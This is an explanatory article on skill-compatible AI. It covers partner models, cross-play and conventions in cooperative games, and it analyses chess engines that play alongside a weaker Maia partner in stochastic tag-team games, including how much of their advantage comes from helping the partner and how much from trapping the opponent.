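# Skill-compatible AI: when a weaker engine makes a better partner than a stronger one

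## Why the strongest player can be a poor partner

A strong AI agent is skill-compatible if it gets good results in a team with a much weaker player, who must continue from the positions the agent leaves. Playing strength does not guarantee this. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built chess agents that lose most ordinary games to Leela, a superhuman open-source engine, but beat it when each is paired with a weak player.

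The problem arises wherever a weaker party has to finish what a stronger one began. Hamade and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that must be ready to hand over to a human at any moment, and a stock-picking program that makes a shortlist for a person to make the final choice from. Researchers mostly study such teams in games, where the score measures the team's success and an experimenter can change one partner and play again.

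Many of the strongest game programs learned by *self-play*, which means training with or against copies of themselves. Leela learned chess this way. Related programs have done well against human experts in Go and the video game Dota without playing humans in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, asked why this lack of human contact did so little harm, and used two small game trees to argue that it would do far more in a shared task.

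### A competitive game and a shared one

In both trees the agent goes left or right, a human (H) then goes left or right, and the game ends with a payoff. In the competitive tree H wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible, so the agent picks the move with the highest payoff after H's most damaging reply. Going right guarantees the agent 3, because H's best reply is left, and going left guarantees no more than that. The agent therefore goes right, expecting 3. H then mistakenly goes right as well, and the agent gets 7.

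In the other tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent assumes that H will choose what is best for the pair, so it goes left, where the branch can end in a payoff of 8. H again mistakenly goes left, and each player gets 1, the worst payoff in the tree.

Let *u*(*a*, *h*) be the payoff when the agent plays *a* and the human plays *h*. In the competitive game, the agent chooses the *a* that maximises min*ₕ* *u*(*a*, *h*), giving a value *v*. The payoff is at least *v* whatever the human does, because *v* already assumes the most harmful reply. In the shared game, the agent chooses the *a* that maximises max*ₕ* *u*(*a*, *h*), which assumes the most helpful reply, so the payoff is at most that value. The agent would therefore get at least 3 in the competitive game, but 8 was only the best possible result in the shared game, and nothing in the agent's calculation limited how far below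 8 the payoff could fall.

Self-play inherits both properties. If it converges, it reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the floor, and an opponent's errors can only add to the score. A trained network only approximates such a strategy, so in practice the floor is less secure. Two copies of an agent in the shared game also reach an equilibrium, but both head for the 8 and get it every time, so training never penalizes the agent for choosing a branch on which one slip by the partner loses 7 points.

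Suppose now that the agent has an estimate of *p*, the probability that H errs. The left-hand branch is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 1·*p* = 8 − 7*p* on average. Suppose also, for illustration, that the right-hand branch is worth 4 whatever H does. Left is then the better choice as long as *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that estimates *p* at 10% when it is actually 30% is off by 20 points and still chooses correctly, while one that estimates 50% when it is actually 65% is off by only 15 points but chooses left and averages 3.45 instead of 4. The accuracy the agent needs therefore depends on which decisions its errors would change.

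### Terms for training and testing

That estimate of *p* is a very small *partner model*, a program that predicts what the teammate will do and that the agent uses in training or in choosing its moves. In the chess experiments the usual partner model is Maia, a family of programs that predict the moves of human players at a given rating. Maia was built by *behaviour cloning*, which means training a model to predict the action a human took in each recorded situation, in this case from tens of millions of human chess games.

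Once the partner's behaviour is fixed, the agent can look for the *best response*, the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) that scores highest with that partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and score a point only if they pull the same one. If the partner always pulls the fourth lever, the best response is to pull it too. Hu and colleagues point out that if we could accurately predict what people will do, playing with them would only require learning a best response to those predictions.

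The lever game also shows why researchers test agents in *cross-play*, with partners they did not train with, such as agents from another training run. A pair that learns by self-play settles on some lever and scores 1 every time. Two agents from separate runs have no reason to choose the same lever, so they score 0.1 on average. Hu and colleagues recommend cross-play as an easy first test of whether an agent might work with humans, because an agent that fails with another product of its own training method is unlikely to succeed with a person. Passing the test does not show that an agent will work with people, however. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of human and AI play in the card game Hanabi, warns that if people rely on implicit conventions that AI agents do not use, good results in self-play and cross-play may measure little more than compatibility with other AI agents.

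Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many experiments instead use a *human proxy*, a model trained on human games. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings of human play into two sets and trained a model to imitate the play in each. They trained an agent with one model and tested it with the other, which was the proxy. They also trained an agent directly with the proxy and used its score as the *gold standard*, which is the score of an agent that has access to the same partner model it is tested with, or to one built from far more data.

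Two related fields study how agents cooperate with partners they have never met. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as cooperating on the fly without joint training or an agreed protocol. The agent shares an objective with its teammates and may know something about them beforehand, but it cannot change how they behave. Zero-shot coordination is narrower. The agent must cooperate well from the first game, usually with a partner that someone else trained independently by the same method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ad hoc teamwork, where teammates may come from any method. Hu and colleagues add that ad hoc agents typically learn about their teammates during play, whereas a zero-shot agent starts play with a finished policy and may assume that its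 partner has also prepared to play with a stranger.

Mirsky and colleagues draw the boundary differently, treating zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. When judging experiments, it is more useful to distinguish the two by where the partner came from. No training algorithm produces a human partner, so a test with people is ad hoc teamwork even when the agent's designers used a zero-shot method. Chess with Maia is also ad hoc teamwork, because the designers can study the weak partner as closely as they like but cannot change it.

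### Three reasons for failure

A strong policy can fail its partner because it chooses moves as if the partner will also play optimally. This happens in chess, as it did in the shared-reward tree. Hamade and colleagues describe human players who copy an engine's recommended move and then cannot follow it up. The move is good in that a stronger player could win from the resulting position, but the winning continuation is too hard for the weaker player to find.

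When an agent relies on a private convention, giving it a more skilled partner does not help. A *convention* is a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. The code works between two agents from the same training run, but a newcomer has no way to deduce it, however skilled.

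The remaining cause is a situation the agent never saw in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, isolate this cause in the Button Game. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses any one of *N* buttons. This lights one of 2*N* bulbs, and whether the bulb's number is odd or even reveals the animal. The other player, Bob, sees the bulb and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. They don't need to agree on which button to use, because every button reveals the animal. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately by self-play, the Bobs did badly with other pairs' Alices, because each had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice tended to light. They then trained a Bob as the best response to an Alice who presses buttons at random. This Bob scored perfectly with all the Alices because its training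 had covered every bulb, even though random pressing is a very poor model of any particular Alice.

The score alone does not distinguish these three faults. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) observe in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where the players used it. The drop may not show even that a convention existed, since scores in the Button Game also collapse, though the game calls for no convention. Gessler and colleagues list another possible cause, that one of the training runs went badly.

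*When Will You Hand It Over?* (Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues, 2026) traces a simulated robot's failure with new partners to timing. The humanoid robot was trained to take a parcel from a giver that was also a learned agent. In two training runs, it completed 95% and 90% of handovers with its own giver, but 31% with scripted givers it had not encountered before. The researchers then changed one property of the learned giver at a time. Removing its fine corrections of position and tilt changed almost nothing. Making it start one second late cut success from 95% to 6% in one run and, on a repeat measurement, from 87% to 34% in the other. A scripted giver that started early and moved quickly, without hesitation or sway, raised success to 80% and 65%. The two agents had shared a reward that penalised delay, so the learned giver always started at once and the robot learned to reach for the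 parcel at one fixed moment.

Khoshnazar and colleagues call this a timing convention, but it is just as much a gap in training, since the robot had never worked with a giver that started late. They filled that gap with 300 further training updates in which the giver waited a random time of up to one second, a delay the robot could not observe directly. Success with the unfamiliar scripted givers rose to 80% in both runs, against 35% and 41% after the same amount of extra training without delays. The researchers varied only the giver's start time, the property that mattered, and used no data on how people hand things over. Whether this would be enough for people is unknown, because every giver in the experiment was a program. Cross-play between the two runs would have done little to reveal the problem, since the robots succeeded 96% and 80% of the time with each other's givers, which had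 learned the same prompt start.

The main fault varies by game. In chess with a weak teammate, the strong player mainly fails by expecting good moves from its partner, while in Hanabi it fails by relying on private conventions. The cause is disputed for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Carroll and colleagues stress the agent's false expectations of its partner, while Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the failure between separately trained agents to unfamiliar situations.

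### Three scores to compare

Measuring the value of a partner model requires three team scores, all with the same partner: *S*, with the strong agent that ignores the partner's weaknesses; *M*, with an agent that has a partner model; and the gold standard *G*, with an agent whose partner model is accurate. The model raises the score by *M* − *S*, and its inaccuracy accounts for the remaining gap, *G* − *M*. If the scores were 60, 90 and 100, the model would have recovered 30 of the 40 points available from better knowledge of the partner.

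The subtraction can mislead because an agent that trains with a cloned human also encounters more varied situations than one that trains with its own copy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this variety, rather than knowledge of humans, might explain their agent's advantage, though they thought it unlikely. The Button Game and the robot handover both show that variety alone can correct much of an agent's weakness as a partner, so the comparison would be much more informative if it included another agent trained with varied partners or situations but no human data.

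*G* also differs from the score that a strong agent reaches with a copy of itself. A weak partner lowers what any team can achieve, so Carroll and colleagues' gold standard is below the self-play score. The gold standard is not a strict maximum, because an agent with a perfect model of its partner can still search or train imperfectly. For example, the chess agent that Hamade and colleagues describe as a "type of gold standard agent" has models of the other players but looks only a short way ahead.

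The gold standard is unavailable with real people because nobody can model a person exactly. Experiments with human partners can compare *S* with *M*, and sometimes with the score of two humans together, but they cannot measure how much a perfect model would have added.

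## Chess with a weaker partner who moves at random times

When the weak partner is a program, a copy of it can predict its moves exactly. Hamade and colleagues used this in a form of chess they call the stochastic tag team. Two players share the white pieces and two share the black. Each team has a senior, usually a strong engine, and a much weaker junior. Before every move, a fair coin determines whether the senior or the junior of the side to move will play it. That player chooses the move without consulting anyone.

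The coin makes long, exact plans risky. If the senior sees a win that needs three more precise moves from its own side, there is a 7/8 chance that the junior will have to find at least one of them. But the senior can't just keep the game simple for the junior, because the opposing team also has a strong senior that will punish weak moves and a weak junior whose mistakes are worth exploiting. Hamade and colleagues made the turns random so that no agent could avoid the problem by predicting exactly who would move when.

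Hamade and colleagues wanted to build a skill-compatible chess engine rather than a better one. Earlier work on human-AI teams mostly concerned partners who act at the same time, whereas here one partner continues from the position the other has left. From this they also derive a practical meaning for "interpretable", by which a strong engine's move is interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. The weaker player need not understand why the move was good, which suits chess because many good moves have no short explanation.

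The coin also prevents the tag team from giving each move to the player who suits the position, which is one way mixed teams can succeed. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) teamed Leela with Maia and used a trained network instead of a coin to combine them. Shoresh found a high potential for synergy, and the network learned to recognise where each player had the advantage better than a chess expert did. In the tag team, the senior can help its partner only by influencing which positions the partner will face.

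### Leela, Maia and tree search

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network has two outputs for any position. The *policy* gives each possible move a probability, a first guess at how promising the move is. The *value* estimates how well the side to move is likely to do.

Leela then improves on these first guesses with a tree search. Each round of the search starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. At each step down the tree, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains, the search follows the move with the highest value of

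*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average value the search has found after the move, *P* is the probability the policy gave the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the number of visits to the position before the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that the policy gives a high probability and that the search has seldom tried. This term shrinks as visits increase, so the search then mostly tries moves with a high *Q*. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has visited most.

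The search uses the same network for every future move on both sides, so Leela chooses its move as if players like itself would make all the later ones. That assumption is reasonable in an ordinary game against a strong opponent, but in the tag team it is wrong for about half the moves on each side.

Hamade and colleagues used a small Leela network and let it search 1,500 nodes (positions in the search tree) per move. It scored 59%, give or take 3 points, against Stockfish 13, a strong engine of the older type. They used a published comparison of Stockfish with human ratings to estimate that their Leela plays at about 3050 Elo (the standard chess rating scale), which is still superhuman. More nodes would have made it stronger but slower, and they needed thousands of games.

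Maia has the same kind of network, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained it on human games from Lichess, an online chess site (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. The policy predicts the next move a person in that band would make, and the value predicts whether the player to move will win. The network's input is the current position and the last six moves by each player.

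Maia plays the move to which its policy gives the highest probability, without searching. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even ten rounds of search made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Without search, Maia 1100 correctly predicted 50.8% of moves in the rating band where it was most accurate. One strong version of Leela matched about 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it is a poor guide to what a weak player in particular will do.

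The junior in the main experiment is Maia 1100, the weakest version of Maia. It was trained on games by players in roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess, but it plays better than they do. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing it to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, because Maia is designed to play the typical move and many individual quirks average out. Maia 1100's public Lichess account has had a rating of 1582 in classical (slow) games, a little above the site mean of 1525 reported by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg. The junior is therefore closer to an average online player than to a beginner, though still far weaker than Leela.

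### Three ways to build the senior

Hamade and colleagues built three seniors, TREE, EXP and ATT, to compare with Leela. All of them make use of Maia 1100.

TREE is Maia with a tree search added. It searches as Leela does, but uses Maia's policy to suggest moves and Maia's value to judge the resulting positions. A move that the policy puts at 30% starts with an exploration term thirty times as large as that of a move at 1%, so the search spends little time on moves that a weak player would hardly consider. Maia's value comes from the results of games between 1100-rated players, so it should favour positions that such players tend to win, even where a perfect player would only draw.

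TREE in effect plays as if everyone had Maia's habits but looked further ahead. It needs no strong engine, and it doesn't model the coin or Leela, although Leela will make about half of the opposing team's moves. It also doesn't simulate its partner faithfully, because Maia predicts people less accurately when search is added.

EXP, short for "expector", works out the consequences of the coin explicitly. Chess players call a single move by one side a *ply*. After EXP's move, the opposing team plays the next ply and EXP's own team plays the one after. In each case the mover may be the senior, written 1, or the junior, written 0. This gives four possible orders: 11, 10, 01 and 00, with the opponent first. EXP chooses

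*m* = argmaxₘ E[*w* | (*m*, *s*)], with *s* drawn from {00, 01, 10, 11}

where *w* is the team's probability of winning after the two plies. As the coin is fair, the expectation is just the plain average of the four results.

To compute it, EXP simulates the other three players' moves using models of them, and estimates *w* using a strong engine. Hamade and colleagues used Maia 1100 as the model of a junior and Leela at 300 nodes as the strong engine. EXP compares only the top five moves, because checking every legal move might have taken hundreds of times as much computation.

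The following example uses invented numbers. EXP is considering two moves, A and B, and has estimated its team's percentage chance of winning for each order of movers.

| Opponent's next mover | Own team's next mover | After move A | After move B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Senior | 60 | 56 |
| Senior | Junior | 40 | 53 |
| Junior | Senior | 64 | 62 |
| Junior | Junior | 44 | 59 |
| **Average** | | **52** | **57.5** |

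An engine that assumes strong play throughout uses only the first row and picks A, which scores 60 to B's 56. EXP picks B. If the junior has to continue after A, the team loses 20 points, perhaps because there is only one good continuation and it is hard to see, whereas after B the team loses just 3.

B would still be the right choice if some of EXP's information were wrong. If the junior made the team's next move with probability *p* instead of one half, and the opponent's coin stayed fair, A would be worth 62 − 20*p* and B would be worth 59 − 3*p*, so A is better only when *p* is below about 18%. With a fair coin, B would remain the right choice even if the model of the junior underrated the results after A by up to 11 points in both of the rows where the junior moves.

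EXP looks only two plies ahead, then relies on Leela's evaluation, which again assumes that strong players make all the moves. Hamade and colleagues call EXP a type of gold standard.

ATT, the "attuned" agent, learns from tag-team games instead of simulating the other players at each move. Hamade and colleagues had two identical teams of Leela and Maia play each other 10,000 times, and used 80% of the games for training and the rest for validation and testing. They started from Leela's network and ran 10,000 training steps at a low learning rate. They trained the policy on the moves of both players, and the value on the outcomes of games in which Maia makes about half the moves. The value could therefore be lower for positions that Leela would win alone but a mixed team often does not.

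ATT therefore uses no separate model of its partner during play. Anything it has learned about Maia is in its altered network, and it still searches as Leela does. The changes are modest enough that its moves remain similar to Leela's. Making ATT also takes fairly little compute. On four Tesla K80 graphics cards, generating the games took about ten hours and training took about three. Hamade and colleagues repeated the training eight times to check that their result was not due to chance, and the eight versions scored between 53.5% and 56.0% against the Leela team.

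### The scores

In the main test, each senior partnered Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and Maia 1100. Hamade and colleagues measured the *win-share*, which is wins plus half the draws, divided by games played. They also had each agent play ordinary chess against Leela, with no juniors. The results for the three agents, and for Maia in the senior's place, were as follows.

| Senior | Win-share with Maia, against Leela and Maia | Win-share alone, against Leela |
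|---|---|---|
| TREE | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| EXP | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| ATT | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 0.0% |

The two columns differ most for TREE, which scores almost nothing in ordinary chess but does slightly better than ATT in the team.

Chess players may find these results easier to judge as Elo differences. A win-share of *p* corresponds to a difference of 400 · log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points. EXP's team, with 66.5%, is about 119 points stronger than Leela's team, but EXP alone, with 14% in ordinary chess, is about 315 points weaker than Leela. TREE's team is about 45 points stronger than Leela's and ATT's about 35, while ATT alone is about 338 points weaker than Leela. TREE alone scored 0.5%, a deficit of roughly 920 points, but a handful of games can change this figure greatly when the share is so close to zero, and a share of 1% would give a deficit of 798.

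The team figures measure the senior and junior together. The junior makes about half of a team's moves and is the same program on both sides, so a senior can make a difference only through the other half. A gain of 119 points is therefore large.

Chance is a serious problem in this format because some sequences of coin tosses make one colour's junior move at the worst moments. Counting each junior's moves is not enough to identify these sequences, since the order also matters. Hamade and colleagues therefore used each sequence for two games, with the teams exchanging colours in between, and drew the sequences for all the agents from the same set. If a sequence favours White so strongly that White wins both games, each team gets one win.

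Such pairs favour neither team, but they pull the win-share towards 50%. If, for example, a fifth of the sequences decided the game in this way, EXP's overall 66.5% would mean that it scored about 70.6% on the others. The reported margins may therefore understate how much the choice of senior matters when the coin doesn't decide the game.

Each result rests on between 1,000 and 10,000 games. If *w* and *l* are the proportions of wins and losses in *n* games, the standard error of the win-share is

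½ √[(*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²) / *n*]

The standard error is at most 0.5/√*n* for *n* games, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 games and about 1.6 points for 1,000. Draws make it smaller. The formula treats the games as independent, but the two games of a pair share a sequence of tosses. A lopsided sequence gives each team one win, so totals vary less than they would if the games were independent, and the formula probably overstates the error slightly.

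In the tag team, the standard error for TREE, EXP and ATT is at most half a point, so even ATT's 5-point lead over an equal score is at least ten standard errors, far more than luck would produce. The order of TREE and ATT is less certain, because they are 1.5 points apart and the eight versions of ATT differed from one another by more than that.

### Could something else explain the wins?

None of the three new agents scores above 14% against Leela in games without juniors, so their success with juniors doesn't come from simply being better at chess.

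A senior weaker than Leela is not always a better fit for a weak junior. Hamade and colleagues tested the extreme case by using Maia 1100 as both senior and junior, so that it made every move for its team. Similarity between the partners did not make up for such weak play, and the team scored only 7.5%, about 436 Elo points worse than Leela's.

An agent's strength on its own does not predict these team scores. EXP and ATT are almost equally strong in ordinary chess, scoring 14.0% and 12.5% against Leela, but EXP scores 11.5 points more in the team. TREE is far weaker than ATT alone but does at least about as well with a partner. These comparisons count against the idea that a senior of middling strength would do best, which Maia's failure leaves open because Maia is so weak.

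EXP's results when it played alone also need careful interpretation, because its rule gives half the weight to the opposing junior's replies and half to its own junior's continuations. If it kept that rule in ordinary chess, some of its losses came from expecting moves by juniors who weren't playing. Leela had the opposite problem in the tag team.

A variant of ATT gives the clearest sign that playing strength and value as a partner can conflict. Hamade and colleagues suspected that learning Maia's moves was making ATT's policy worse, since half of its training examples came from a weak player. They trained another version whose policy learned only from Leela's moves, while its value still learned from games in which Maia took part. As they expected, this version was much stronger alone. It scored 36.5% against Leela, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary ATT (12.5% in their main results).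 That put it about 96 Elo points below Leela, while the ordinary ATT was more than 300 below.

In the tag team, the stronger version did worse, with 52% compared with 55%, and fell below even the weakest of the eight ordinary versions. Hamade and colleagues suspect that learning Maia's moves helps because ATT then searches partly along the lines that Maia would play, as TREE does. The comparison is imperfect because the stronger version learned from 40,000 games instead of 10,000. Leaving out Maia's moves had halved the training data and made it less varied, so they had to add games. Extra games are unlikely to make an agent a worse partner, however, so their explanation is plausible.

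The variant still beat Leela's team by a small margin. Its policy had never learned any of Maia's moves, so this advantage presumably came from its value function, which had learned to judge positions by how well a mixed team does from them.

### What the partner model added

A Leela team would score 50% against an identical team, so 50% is the score *S* of a senior that ignores its partner's weakness. If EXP's 66.5% is taken as the gold standard *G*, knowing the other players added 16.5 points, of which TREE gained 6.5 and ATT 5. Part of the gain comes from creating positions that are difficult for the opposing junior rather than from helping the partner.

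TREE and EXP both use Maia 1100 as their partner model, so an inaccurate partner model doesn't explain the difference between them. EXP also knows about the coin, has a model of the opposing senior, and judges positions with Leela's much better network. It uses more computation too, since five moves with four orders each make 20 positions, and evaluating each with 300 nodes takes 6,000 nodes before it simulates any replies. Leela has 1,500 nodes for the whole decision. The extra computation cannot be the whole explanation, because EXP remains well behind Leela in ordinary chess, but it prevents an exact comparison of what each piece of knowledge contributes.

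TREE's result suggests that a partner model can be useful even when it is used imprecisely. TREE's search distorts Maia's habits and ignores the coin, but it still gains 6.5 points over Leela. These games cannot show how much error in the model itself an agent could tolerate, because Maia was both the model and the junior partner.

### Every junior was a program

No people played in these games, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work. Maia was trained on human games, but a Maia-based agent can predict Maia's moves more easily than a person's.

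With a human partner rated around 1100, EXP's model would predict the wrong move about half the time, judging by the accuracy that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured. Some of those errors would be harmless, as when two moves lead to equally good positions. But they also found that Maia tends to predict good human moves better than bad ones. Although it predicts large mistakes better than Leela does, it is least reliable on bad moves, which the senior most needs to foresee. A person may also play more erratically than Maia, which plays like a committee, and may learn over several games what the senior is trying to do, whereas the Maia in these matches never changes.

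People have played on the same side as Maia in a different format. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants rated from 400 to 2200 played White together with Maia 1500. One partner named a type of piece and the other chose the move, and the person could switch between the two roles. The AI teammate was always Maia 1500, so we can't use these games to compare a senior such as EXP with Leela as a person's partner.

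## How much of the chess advantage comes from helping the partner

The tag-team scores do not show how a senior won its games. Both sides have a weak junior, so a senior can gain by leaving its own junior positions that are easy to play, or by leaving the opposing junior positions where it is likely to make mistakes. Setting such traps does not help the partner, and it would be useless in the situations that motivated the research, since a car that hands over to its driver has no weak opponent to trap.

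### What each move costs

To find out where the wins came from, Hamade and colleagues examined individual moves. They define a move's *win probability loss* as how many percentage points it takes off the mover's chance of winning. The best move has a loss of zero. If a strong engine estimates White's chance of winning at 60% before White's move and 52% after it, the move has lost 8 points. The estimates came from a separate copy of Leela with the same settings as the senior, though it was stronger in practice because it evaluated positions several times and kept its earlier results.

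These estimates assume strong play from then on. A senior therefore loses nothing by this measure when it leaves its junior in a difficult position, and the damage appears only when the junior errs. But it loses points immediately if it plays a slightly weaker move to make the position easier. In the earlier invented example, move A was worth 60 with strong players and move B 56, so EXP's choice of B would count as a loss of about 4 points.

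The average losses per move in each agent's games against the Leela team were:

| Player | TREE's games | EXP's games | ATT's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new senior | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Leela | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| The new senior's junior | 3.57 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Leela's junior | 4.46 | 4.21 | 4.19 |

All three new seniors make worse moves than Leela by this measure, but their juniors make better moves than Leela's junior, even though both juniors are the same program. EXP loses 0.21 more points per move than Leela, while its junior loses 0.84 fewer than the opposing junior. Over one move by each member, EXP's team therefore loses 0.63 fewer points than Leela's. The difference is 0.13 for TREE and 0.16 for ATT. TREE produces the widest gap between the juniors, but its own weaker moves cancel most of the gain.

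The gap of 0.84 could arise in different ways. If Maia would lose 3.8 points a move in a game where no other player took account of it, EXP could produce the gap by cutting its own junior's loss to 2.96 without changing the other junior's, or by raising the other junior's loss to 4.64 without helping its own. Both juniors play in the same game, so neither one's loss is a neutral baseline.

The juniors also face different positions. EXP's team is ahead more often, and a player with a 90% chance of winning has far more to lose in one move than a player with a 10% chance. Hamade and colleagues found that the gap between the juniors grew as the position came closer to a win.

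### Separating help from harm

The coin tosses offer a way to separate the two. Sometimes the opposing junior has to reply to EXP, and sometimes, purely by chance, it has to reply to EXP's junior. In both cases the move it replies to came from a position that EXP's team faced. If it errs more after EXP's moves, EXP is doing something to it that Maia's moves do not. With *L* for average loss, the trapping effect (Hamade and colleagues call it "tricking") is

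trapping = *L*(opposing junior, just after the senior) − *L*(opposing junior, just after the senior's junior)

Helping takes two plies, because an opponent moves before the partner does:

helping = *L*(own junior, two plies after the junior) − *L*(own junior, two plies after the senior)

Hamade and colleagues calculated this separately for cases where the opposing junior moved in between and cases where the opposing senior did. (The formula in their appendix has the opposite sign, but only the sign used here agrees with the juniors' average losses.) Finally, they compared the two juniors on moves where no senior had made either of the previous two moves. Any remaining gap is an *indirect effect* of earlier choices that shaped the game. The figures in brackets are Leela's own effects in the same games.

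| Effect, in points of loss | TREE | EXP | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapping | 0.54 (−0.03) | 1.38 (−0.27) | 0.25 (−0.01) |
| Helping, opposing junior in between | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Helping, opposing senior in between | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Indirect | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

Leela's trapping figures are zero or slightly negative, so a weak opponent errs no more after Leela's moves than after Maia's. All three new seniors set traps, and EXP's are by far the most effective.

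A positive helping figure does not by itself show that a senior makes allowance for its partner, because Leela's figures are positive too. The figure has to be compared with Leela's. ATT fails this comparison, and Hamade and colleagues report no helping effect for it. They do report one for TREE, but when the opposing junior moves in between, TREE's lead over Leela is only 0.10, about the size of the error.

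EXP clearly helps its junior, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which opponent moves between them. A fair coin makes every order of movers equally common, so the published averages can be combined to estimate the effect in each case. After a junior's move and a reply by Leela, EXP's junior loses about 4.2 points, compared with about 2.3 if EXP made the earlier move. When the opposing junior replies, the losses are about 3.8 and 3.2, so EXP helps more after Leela's replies, when its junior would otherwise lose more.

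Hamade and colleagues think the smaller figure reflects EXP's tendency to trap the opposing junior when that junior moves next. But EXP chooses its move before the coin decides who will reply, so it cannot change its aim depending on who replies. The same move can still have different effects. If the opposing junior replies, it may fall into a trap and EXP's team gains immediately, but if Leela replies, the gain has to come from the partner's next move.

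Comparing EXP's 1.88 with Leela's 0.12 also somewhat overstates EXP's advantage. Leela's junior moves after a reply by EXP, whose traps can undo anything Leela had prepared, whereas EXP's junior moves after a reply by Leela. The comparison with a junior in between is fairer because Maia makes the intervening move on both sides, and there EXP leads Leela by 0.31 points.

EXP's benefits are short-lived. When neither senior has moved for two plies, EXP's junior does slightly worse than the opposing junior, by 0.18 points. This may be partly because EXP's junior is more often in a winning position and has more to lose. Still, there is no sign that EXP leaves its partner a game that stays easier to play. Such lasting help would matter in a handover where the weaker party keeps control for some time.

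TREE and ATT show the reverse pattern. On moves that no senior has recently influenced, the gap between the juniors is still 0.56 points in TREE's games and 0.37 in ATT's, compared with 0.89 and 0.42 over all moves. Most of these two seniors' effect therefore comes from the kind of game they steer towards. But like the original gap, this indirect effect is a difference between the two juniors, so it doesn't show whether TREE is reaching positions that suit its own junior or positions that are hard for the other one.

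Hamade and colleagues checked the trapping results by having both seniors choose moves in the same positions and measuring Maia's loss on the reply. In positions that Leela's team had faced, Maia lost 4.47 points after EXP's moves and 3.25 after Leela's. In positions that EXP's team had faced, it lost 4.39 after EXP's moves and 3.65 after Leela's. EXP's traps therefore work in positions from either team's games. TREE's apparent advantage mostly disappears in this test. In the games, Maia lost 1.25 points more when replying to TREE than to Leela, but in identical positions the difference was only about 0.3. For ATT, the difference fell from 0.59 to about 0.1.

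### EXP with only one aim

Two altered versions of EXP give the most direct evidence of how much each effect is worth in games. Hamade and colleagues built a trapping version that looks one ply ahead instead of two, averaging over a reply by the opposing senior and one by the opposing junior. Its calculation stops before its partner moves, so it cannot choose moves to help its partner.

The helping version looks two plies ahead but always treats the opponent's move as Leela's. Its calculation leaves out blunders by a weak opponent, so it gains nothing from setting traps for one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, it would use only the two rows in which the opposing senior moves next and choose B by 54.5 to 50.

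| Version of EXP | Win-share against Leela and Maia | Lead over an equal score |
|---|---|---|
| Trapping only | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| Helping only | 57.0% | 7.0 points |
| Both | 66.5% | 16.5 points |

Both one-sided versions beat Leela's team, so EXP can win without trying to set traps. But the version that doesn't account for its partner does considerably better than the one that accounts only for its partner. The error for each version is at most 1 point.

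The separate leads add up to 19.5 points, 3 more than EXP achieves with both aims. There is also a gap in Elo, where the one-sided versions lead by about 89 and 49 points and the ordinary EXP by about 119. One reason is that EXP can play only one move at a time. The best trap may leave its own junior in difficulty, so a senior with both aims sometimes has to give up part of one gain to get the other. Another reason is that some moves serve both aims, so adding the separate leads counts their benefit twice.

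This means that helping's share of the 16.5 points depends on what else the agent does. It adds 7 points for an agent that does nothing else, but only 4 for one that already sets traps. By this measure, helping accounts for between about a quarter and two-fifths of EXP's advantage.

Even this range is approximate, because each version's moves can have effects other than the intended one. Some of the helping version's moves may happen to provoke blunders by the opposing junior, and the trapping version may leave its partner good positions by accident. Both versions also use EXP's method of choosing among five candidate moves, which differs from Leela's search. A third version that assumed Leela would make every move would show what this method scores without any allowance for juniors. That score may not be exactly 50%, and it would be a better baseline for both comparisons.

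Hamade and colleagues suspect that trapping the opposing junior is easier than helping the partner because it needs less foresight. The opposing junior may move immediately after EXP, so EXP has to predict only one reply. To help its partner, EXP must also prepare for the opponent's reply, and a move that is easy to follow up after one reply may be hard to follow up after another. EXP also has an exact copy of the opposing junior, Maia, so it can check which blunder Maia would make in a position before deciding whether to create that position. Maia then has an even chance of being the one to reply.

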